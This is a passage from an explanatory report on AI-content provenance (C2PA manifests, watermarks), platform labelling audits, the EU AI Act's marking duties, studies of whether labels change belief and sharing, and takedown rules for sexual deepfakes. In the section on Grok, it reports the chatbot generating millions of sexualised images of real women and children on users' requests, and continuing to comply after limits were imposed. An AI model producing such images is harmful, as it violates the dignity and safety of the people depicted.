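| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, all files | Rijsbosch and colleagues, files with a verifiable manifest |
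|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads with a verifiable manifest (74%) and 8 of the 21 without one (38%). The difference can't be attributed to the manifests alone, because several of the files with manifests also carried SynthID, and platforms may have treated the better-known generators differently.

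Instagram's increase in labelling looks real, because it labelled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used six months earlier. But five files from one account are weak evidence, and Indicator's finding about devices suggests that the result might have been different on another phone.

TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, yet it failed to label OpenAI's two files and Runway's one, all of which had verifiable manifests. X labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but none from Adobe or CapCut. If these platforms ran the three-step check and displayed the result, the generator's name shouldn't matter. The platforms may be looking for particular companies' records, but X doesn't disclose its methods.

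Some labels must also have come from other kinds of detection. Instagram labelled a Luma image and YouTube labelled a Luma video, although neither file had a machine-readable signal. YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May.

### What is left after a download

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, as a viewer might before sharing them elsewhere. Instagram allowed this only for videos and X only for images, and on YouTube they had to use the tools for account owners. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. This fits the design of durable credentials, in which the watermark is meant to survive processing that removes the manifest.

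TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signal. When it labelled a post, the downloaded file contained new metadata and a new set of Content Credentials recording the label. The next platform can read these even though TikTok has removed the generator's original record. But this helps only with files that TikTok labelled, which in this test meant 10 of 17. YouTube did something similar for some posts.

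C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee and had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total includes labels based on watermarks and creators' own disclosures. Nobody outside TikTok knows how many AI-made posts it missed, so the total can't be turned into a success rate.

A California law may soon discourage platforms from stripping provenance data from files. According to Young and colleagues, the state's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data from January 2027, show it to users and, where technically feasible, keep it.

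### Deepfakes already in circulation

Files fresh from a generator are close to a best case. For a harder test, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 recent image and video posts from the four platforms at the end of August. They found these by searching for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". They examined a random sample of 500 of them, 400 from the risk searches and 100 from the AI searches.

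They counted a post as a deepfake if it was AI-made or manipulated and an inexperienced viewer could take it for a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the risk posts. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The study's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but on X and YouTube the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether the platform or the creator had added a label, so automatic detection may account for less than 33%. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added about 40% of the labels in the full sample. Some labels are also easy to miss, since about 40% of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

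The upload test measured whether platforms read a mark and acted on it. The field sample also includes files that were never marked and files that lost their marks through editing or earlier uploads, so its lower figure is unsurprising. With only 43 cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, and the breakdown by platform is even less certain.

The sample can't be used to estimate a rate for all of social media either, because the researchers chose the search words and each platform's recommendation system determined which posts they saw. They never saw deepfakes that platforms had already deleted. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on whether a post was a deepfake about 84% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Five posts in which they had found no clear sign of AI carried an AI label, so they also missed some AI content. The 33% therefore applies to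 fakes that careful people could spot, and the rate may be higher or lower for the most convincing ones.

Platforms have changed their rules since then. In November, X was testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Instagram is putting more of the responsibility on creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook is going further by limiting the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). This gives creators a reason to disclose, but Facebook still has to recognise AI content from creators who don't.

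### What three signals can establish together

Durable credentials give a checker up to three signals (a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint), which may disagree. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results for files that a company creates and signs in a secure cloud service, with a watermark and a fingerprint that both lead to a stored manifest. In one, the file's manifest is missing, the watermark leads to a stored copy and the hash doesn't match. In another, only the fingerprint produces a match.

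Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence. In each of these, either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

The second route helps when a website has deleted the manifest but left the picture unchanged. It doesn't help with the screen recording in the family chat. The watermark might lead to the right manifest, but the hash would differ, and software can't determine from the mismatch whether someone compressed the clip or changed what it shows. Comparing fingerprints can't resolve this either, because two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning may leave its fingerprint the same.

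Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic specialists. This would prevent many false assurances, but it would also hide much of what durable credentials recover on social media, where files are routinely re-encoded. A weak match is poor evidence that a photograph is genuine, but it could still justify a cautious "may be AI-generated" label. Their recommendation allows this if the display clearly separates weak results from strong ones.

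### Real photographs labelled as fake, and the reverse

A record can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. Young and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI", viewers may dismiss a real event as fabricated.

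Their remedy is to show more of the record, including a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so viewers can see how little the edit matters. A watermark alone can't supply those details, and neither can a platform that has discarded the manifest.

The reverse deception passes off a synthetic image as a photograph. Someone who has removed the image's marks and gained use of a trusted signing key could attach a record describing it as a camera picture. The three-step check would succeed because the signature is valid and the hash matches. The fake would be exposed only after someone reports the key's theft and the list of trusted signers or certificates is updated.

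How likely this is depends on where signing happens. Data centres protect their keys well, whereas the owner of an ordinary computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices can't support high-confidence results, and that cameras need a protected area of hardware for signing. Recent phones come closer to this than PCs.

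### The dispute over the standard

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one C2PA-certified checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

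Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, attribute this to the standard itself, which makes revocation checks optional. C2PA made them optional partly to protect privacy, because a checker normally asks the issuer about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would let checkers download a complete list of revoked certificates instead, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids it.

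They found other weaknesses by analysing the protocol mathematically and testing products:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without detection.
- The standard lets signers leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with location data, and a certified checker displayed a false location that the researchers had inserted.
- An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

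In September 2025, seven months before the critique, the C2PA coalition argued that its certificates are a proven technology that PDF documents and websites have relied on for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is well tested, but they object to how the standard combines the parts. A long record of using those parts elsewhere doesn't address that objection.

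C2PA has a better reply to the criticism about expiry. A trusted timestamp can keep a manifest valid after its certificate expires, and signers can add one after signing if the certificate is still valid. This should prevent failures like Arizona's, but only if signers use the option. It also depends on the timestamp, which the critics were able to replace.

The two sides also disagree about certification. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares C2PA's conformance programme with the ones that test Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, without an examination of the product or its source code. They examined version 0.1 of the programme, so its procedures may have improved. But two certified tools gave opposite answers about the Nikon image, and certification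 is meant to prevent that kind of inconsistency.

C2PA has fixed some of this. It says version 2.3 of its standard, from early 2026, changed how software validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues say some of their suggestions were adopted in that version and in the Pixel 10 Pro, but they found that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

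These flaws matter less for AI labels than for proof that a photograph is real. Someone hiding the origin of a synthetic clip can remove the whole manifest with a screen recording, so they don't need to forge a timestamp. But a court or newspaper may need the date, place and signer all to be correct. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on Content Credentials for such purposes yet, and the Nikon case alone is a good reason to follow that advice.

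## The EU's duty to mark and label AI content, and what labels do to sharing

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required AI output to be marked. Providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, must make its audio, images, video and text detectable by software as AI-made. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such a system professionally, must label deepfakes and some text about matters of public interest. Deployers can't rely on the provider's watermark or signed record for this, because viewers can't see either.

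### What needs a mark or a label

The legal meaning of "deepfake" is wider than the everyday one and covers any AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend "existing" to things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented person can count. A product photograph that AI has made more appealing than the product can also count. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because it has no potential to mislead.

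The rule is lighter for obvious satire, fiction and art. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This probably covers the comedian with the dancing politician. But the deployer must tell people that a clip is AI-made by the time they first see it, so a notice on an end card probably comes too late.

The labelling duty applies to text only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. An AI summary of a town council's decision on a newspaper's website is one example. The newspaper can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the summary and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking. If an AI system rewrites the text after an editor approves it, the exemption no longer applies.

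The marking duty for providers covers far more text, but it also has exceptions. Source code, single words, grammar corrections and translations don't need a mark. Anthropic's watermark goes further than the guidelines require, because it runs throughout a translation by Claude.

### Dates and fines

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU published an amending law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Newer systems had to comply from August, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, and deployers got no extra time. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August, but text generated before then needs a label if someone publishes it later.

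A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €30,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €1 million.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, and anyone can complain to them. The EU's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, including those behind many of the best-known chatbots. The marking duty has applied to older systems for only days, so it is too early to know how strict the authorities will be. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

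### The code of practice for AI companies

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice sets out engineering tasks for meeting these four requirements. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and the final version came out on 10 June.

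Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) say in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single marking technique is good enough yet for content that can spread online. Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs therefore need at least a digitally signed record in the metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that only C2PA's technology currently fits the code's description of the signed record, although the code doesn't name it. Companies may add fingerprints or logs of their output, but these aren't enough on their own.

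Plain text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. The code calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens but allows it to be less reliable there than in very long text. The 50-token samples on which a public version of SynthID did so badly would be below that threshold.

Each company must also offer a free detector for its own marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. The general public must be able to use the detector if they may see the content. As an exception, companies may limit detectors for text watermarks to verified experts for now, because an unreliable result could mislead people. Anthropic's private preview follows this pattern.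 A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that can detect its older marks.

A mark is meant to survive compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Today's marks often fail some of these tests, especially paraphrasing. Companies can sign the code anyway because it requires only what is technically feasible and sets no minimum survival rate. Until the field has recognised benchmarks, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks. The robustness rule is therefore hard to fail, at least for a company that documents its tests.

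The interoperability rule has a firmer deadline. At present, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this unnecessary by letting a shared service pass queries to the right detector, including a public indication in the content of which detector to use, or running a joint detector. This should raise the "read" share in the earlier formula.

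The code also requires signatories to guard against the removal of marks. They must keep the signed metadata on files that users feed into their systems, forbid users from deliberately stripping it, and not sell or promote tools made to defeat marks. The ban on stripping metadata is only a contract term, and providers of open-source systems only have to mention it as good practice.

### What a label should look like

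Deployers who follow the code use an icon built around the capital letters "AI". People should be able to recognise it at once, without clicking, and it should normally be part of the picture. A video needs the icon at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. Audio needs a short spoken notice. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage deployers to say whether AI generated the content or only modified it.

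A deployer who relied on a label hidden in a post's description would not comply with the code. The September 2026 audit found many of Instagram's labels hidden this way.

### Who has signed

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the one for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney or TikTok.

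Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but Article 50 binds everyone in its scope. According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its marks are good enough, and national authorities will assess each case individually. The company can also expect more requests for information.

Meta signed only the providers' section of the EU's code of practice on transparency, and the binding measures in that section concern the output of Meta's own AI systems. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, links the decision to the labelling Meta has done on its platforms since 2024. But the code only encourages Meta to preserve the marks on files that users upload to Instagram after making them with other people's tools.

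### One deepfake, from the generator to the evening news

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon uses an online generator to make a realistic video of the mayor announcing that the public swimming pool will close. She posts it on a large social platform as a prank, without a label.

The company behind the generator has to mark the video. If she had used a model running on her own computer, the video might not be marked, because the duty applies to finished AI systems and not to a bare open model that she builds into a system herself.

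She has no duty to label it, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission gives deepfakes that individuals share on social media as an example. Other laws, such as defamation law, still apply to her. If a political consultant had made the same video for a client, the consultant's firm would have had to label it from the first moment.

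The platform has no duty under Article 50 either, because it only distributes the video and didn't decide how to use the generator. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but a platform that strips the signed record during compression doesn't break Article 50.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, fills part of this gap. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. The act lists prominent labels as one possible measure for deepfakes, whatever software produced them. A platform can choose other measures, and one fake video about a swimming pool is unlikely to be a systemic risk. If someone reports the video as illegal, the platform has to process the notice, and whether the video has an AI label should not affect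 the decision.

A neighbour then downloads the video, crops it and posts it on a small local forum. Neither the neighbour nor the forum has a labelling duty under Article 50, and the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk don't apply to the forum. Finally, a regional broadcaster shows the video on the evening news. The broadcaster didn't make the deepfake, so it isn't a deployer, although media law or professional standards may require it to tell viewers the video is a deepfake.

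In this chain, Article 50 requires only the generator's provider to act, by marking the video when it is generated. Anyone who sees the video later depends on that mark surviving and on someone choosing to check for it. There is a good reason for the personal exemption, which protects ordinary people from fines of up to €15 million over a joke. But it leaves visible labelling of viral amateur fakes almost entirely to the platforms.

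Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly described how they handle AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules.

### China and California put duties on platforms

The swimming-pool video would face quite different rules in China, whose labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on all kinds of AI content across public online spaces. The teacher would have to declare that the video is AI-made when she posts it, and the platform would have to check the file's metadata and add a visible notice. The platform labels a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so,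 and as suspected if the platform finds other traces of AI generation.

California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the European approach, but it also puts binding duties on platforms. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and provide a free detector. The law doesn't cover text. The duties on large platforms, those with more than two million monthly users, start in January 2027.

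| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and professional deployers | Providers, platforms and anyone who posts AI content | Large providers; large platforms from January 2027 |
| Must platforms read or keep marks? | Not under Article 50; very large platforms may choose labels to reduce systemic risk | They must read metadata and display a label | They must read standard provenance data, display it and not knowingly strip it |
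| Is removing a mark forbidden? | Not by Article 50; the code requires a ban in providers' terms of use | Yes, if done maliciously, and so is supplying tools for it | For large platforms, but there is no general ban for users |

China's rules cover the most steps in the chain, but they impose a disclosure duty on every private person who posts. California's platform duty seems the better model for closing the EU's largest gap. It would have preserved the mark on the teacher's video without requiring anything of her. It does not help with files that never had a mark, which China's category of "suspected" content is at least meant to address.

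### Whether a label changes what people believe

These laws mainly aim to inform people, and whether that also limits spread has to be tested. Gao and colleagues note that earlier studies found labels could either improve or harm engagement, trust and recognition of misleading posts.

Labels seem to make people more sceptical of fake pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images across two experiments. Some posts had no label, some had a label explaining how the image was made, and some had a label warning that it could mislead. Every label they tested reduced belief in the post's claim.

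Labels on written arguments appear to have much less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

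The two results are compatible. A picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. A policy argument, however, can be just as good whether a person or AI wrote it.

But even with video, a warning may not stop a fake from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who had read the warning and believed that the video was fake.

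### Whether a label reduces sharing

The evidence that labels affect sharing is weaker. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with the post. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made people more likely to think that content was AI-made, but didn't significantly change their intentions to like, comment on or share it.

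In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered both its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label, and may have been too small for the other studies to detect.

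A small effect could still matter for content that is close to sustaining its own spread. Across 21 experiments with 14,133 people, Martel and Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced the sharing of false headlines by 24.7%. Suppose an AI label has a third of that effect, about 8%, and each copy of a clip leads to an average of 0.9 more. Labeling every copy would lower that average to about 0.83 and the average total from 10 copies to just under 6. If only a third of copies were labeled, as with the deepfakes in the September audit, the average total would be about 8.

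This calculation overstates the effect of labels because it uses survey answers as a measure of what people do on their phones. Survey participants pay attention to the posts and know that someone is studying their answers. On a real feed, many people won't notice the icon.

If labelled posts on a live platform get fewer shares than unlabelled ones, the label may not be the reason. Creators who disclose their use of AI may differ from those who don't, and automatic detection catches some generators more often than others. A platform may also change how widely it shows a post after labelling it. A convincing test would randomly withhold the label from some viewers of the same post, which only the platform can do.

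### Harm to true posts, and help to unlabelled false ones

People discount content labeled as AI-generated, even though the label doesn't mean the content is false. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, the label lowered trust in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant a machine had written everything without supervision. A newspaper that labels an accurate AI summary may therefore lose more of its readers' trust than a competitor that uses AI without disclosing it.

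Labels can also make unlabelled content look more reliable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it with fact-checkers' warnings. In one experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Without warnings, they chose 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the other false headlines.

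With these numbers, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if more than about 32% of those headlines carry one. Below that, the extra sharing of unmarked false headlines outweighs the drop in sharing of marked ones. The September audit found labels on 33% of deepfakes, which is very close to that threshold.

The match is only rough, because a warning of falsehood is stronger than an AI label and the break-even point isn't fixed. If people rarely see warnings, they have little reason to think that a post without one has passed a check, so the effect on unlabelled posts should shrink. The danger is greatest when labels are common enough for people to rely on them but many fakes still go unlabelled. Article 50 could lead to that situation, since the large companies will mark nearly everything while people who want to deceive will use tools that don't add marks.

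Defenders of labels have a good reply from the same experiment. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, people would have shared 26.9% of the unmarked false ones, slightly fewer than with no labels. An unmarked headline no longer looked as if it had passed a check. The equivalent for pictures would be to label AI images and also show the signed records of genuine photographs. This requires trustworthy camera signatures, and the Nikon case shows that they aren't always trustworthy.

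More detailed labels, like those suggested earlier for lightly edited photographs, could also correct the assumption that labeled content was made entirely by AI. The code encourages such detail but doesn't require it.

Martel and Rand found that warnings reduced the sharing of false headlines by 16.7% even among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least. This counters the common objection that warnings only work on people who already trust whoever issues them. However, those warnings told people that a claim was false, while Article 50 only requires a label to disclose that AI made or altered the content.

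## Removing sexual deepfakes: takedown deadlines and blocking re-uploads

Labeling a fake nude as AI-made does little for the person whose face appears in it, because the picture can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake. The obvious remedy is to remove it and stop people from posting it again. US law now gives platforms 48 hours to remove such a picture after a victim's request, and India gives them three hours to comply with an official removal order.

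### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, formerly Twitter. When users mention it in a thread, it replies there with a public post. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav, a news aggregator. Many people used it to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis.

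The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them (1.8 million) were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share gives about 3 million sexualised images.

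The percentages differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women, while the Center also counted men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the Center's estimate of 23,000 images of children, which comes from only about 100 images in the sample. Even with no classification errors, the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. The Center also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

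Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone making a sexual deepfake used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, one public request replaced all these steps because Grok's reply was already a post. Nobody had a chance to intervene between the picture's creation and its release.

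X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in images on 14 January. It also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. According to Engadget, the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools altogether, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, condemns such tools but thinks the ban is too broad to be constitutional.

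Grok kept making sexual deepfakes after the January limits. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers' software could still retrieve. The researchers confirmed that in 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of the 1,526, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, possibly because X or the user had deleted them. If all of those were sexual deepfakes, the share would be just under 6%.

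The figures of 65% and 3% of images aren't directly comparable, because the Center counted any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. The limits probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much.

The nine most active of the 839 users accounted for about a fifth of the 1,526 cases. Suspending their accounts might have prevented around 300 cases in this sample alone, at least until they opened new accounts.

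### The American 48-hour deadline

The United States already had a law on such pictures when the Grok episode began, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), signed on 19 May 2025. Publishing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent immediately became punishable by up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor by up to three. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so their duties began on 19 May 2026.

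Suppose a student finds a fake nude of herself on a social platform. She sends a written request with her signature, enough information to find the picture, a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and her contact details. Someone she authorises can do this for her. The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, she doesn't have to report each duplicate, and the 48-hour limit applies to duplicates too. A platform that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the agency's enforcement notice (FTC (2026)).

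The act covers real and AI-made pictures, but it takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law. Many of the Grok edits, such as those that put a clothed person in a bikini, may fall outside that definition.

The 48 hours start when the request arrives, and most of the harm may already have happened by then. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. In the invented example from the first section, removing every copy after three days left a total of about 4.7 copies, and removing every copy after a week left 9.3. If platforms take the full 48 hours, each copy is removed after three days if the student finds and reports it in one day, and after a week if she takes five.

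### India's three hours

India amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. Platforms must now comply with a government or court order within three hours instead of 36, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026). The amendments bring AI-made material explicitly under the rules, but the shorter deadlines apply to all unlawful content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that platforms have wider duties to look for unlawful material themselves.

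In the example, cutting the deadline from 48 hours to three would reduce the total from 4.7 copies to about 2 if the student finds each copy after a day. If she takes five days, the total would fall only from 9.3 to about 8. A short deadline therefore helps most when victims learn of the picture quickly.

But the two deadlines start at different points. The American 48 hours begin when the victim makes a request, whereas India's three hours begin once an authority has issued an order. If a victim in India has to wait two days for that order, the Indian route takes longer overall.

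### How a shared code blocks copies

Removing a post does nothing about the next upload of the same picture. For that, platforms can use perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when a picture changes slightly. StopNCII, a service for adults, collects such codes from victims and shares them with platforms. For minors, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a service called Take It Down, which shares its name with the law but is separate from it. The process works like this:

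1. The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, and software there computes the code.
2. Her device sends only the code to the service. The picture never leaves it.
3. The service adds the code to a list that participating platforms can use.
4. Each platform computes the code of every new upload and counts the positions in which it differs from each code on the list. This number is the distance.
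5. If the distance is within a set limit, the platform blocks the upload or asks a moderator to look at it.

One simple way to compute a code is to shrink the picture to a four-by-four grid of grey squares. The software writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others, which gives 16 digits. Compressing the picture changes nearly all of its data but hardly affects which squares are brighter than average, so the code stays almost the same.

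Suppose the student's picture has the code 1011 0010 1110 0100, and a platform receives four uploads:

| Upload | Code | Distance | Limit of 1 | Limit of 3 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 1011 0010 1110 0110 | 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy with a caption | 1001 0110 1110 0101 | 3 | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stranger's beach photo | 1010 0011 1010 0000 | 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly blocked |
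| Heavily cropped copy | 0011 1010 0110 1110 | 5 | Missed | Missed | Blocked |

No limit would catch the cropped copy without also blocking the beach photo. Raising the limit also quickly increases false matches. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, about 0.03% would fall within a distance of 1, about 1% within 3 and more than 10% within 5.

Longer codes make chance matches much rarer. With 64 digits and a limit of 12, the same proportion as 3 out of 16, only about one unrelated picture in 4.4 million would match a given code by chance. But a platform compares each upload with every code on its list. With a million codes, about one innocent upload in five would match at least one, so a large list needs even longer codes or a stricter limit. The codes of real pictures also resemble each other more than random codes do, which raises the rate further.

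Keeping the picture on the victim's device protects her privacy, but the service then can't check what image the code stands for. Someone could get a lawful photograph blocked by submitting its code. A platform can guard against this by having a person look at the first upload that matches a new code.

### New variants, other sites and private chats

A list of codes works against copies of a picture, but an image generator can make a new picture each time. If someone asks for another fake of the same student in a different pose, the brightest squares will be in different places, and the distance between the two pictures' codes will probably be large. The student then has to find and report the new picture too. The American duty to remove duplicates doesn't cover it either, because that duty applies only to identical copies.

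Variants like this are common. Fontana and colleagues found that 20.2% of the conversations they confirmed included a request to change the pose or camera angle, and that 75% combined at least two kinds of edit. Because each request may look harmless on its own, they recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation, including the original photograph and any reference pictures. When a generator is built into a platform, refusing the request is much more useful than matching codes afterwards.

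A hash list blocks even exact copies only on the platforms that use it. The FTC recommends only that platforms consider hashing and sharing the codes, and sites that exist to publish sexual deepfakes have no reason to join. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied three forums where people make such images. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, new US regulation didn't suppress activity there. The study came out in February, before the platform duties applied, so it doesn't test the 48-hour rule. It suggests, however, that the threat of prosecution hadn't driven these communities away.

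Removal is even harder in private channels. Indicator points out that many of these pictures circulate in private groups, in messages that disappear before the victim can see them. The FTC counts messaging services among the platforms the act can cover, but a victim can't report a message she has never seen. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the service can't read them, so any comparison of pictures would have to happen on users' phones instead of the service's servers.

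### What happens to reported images

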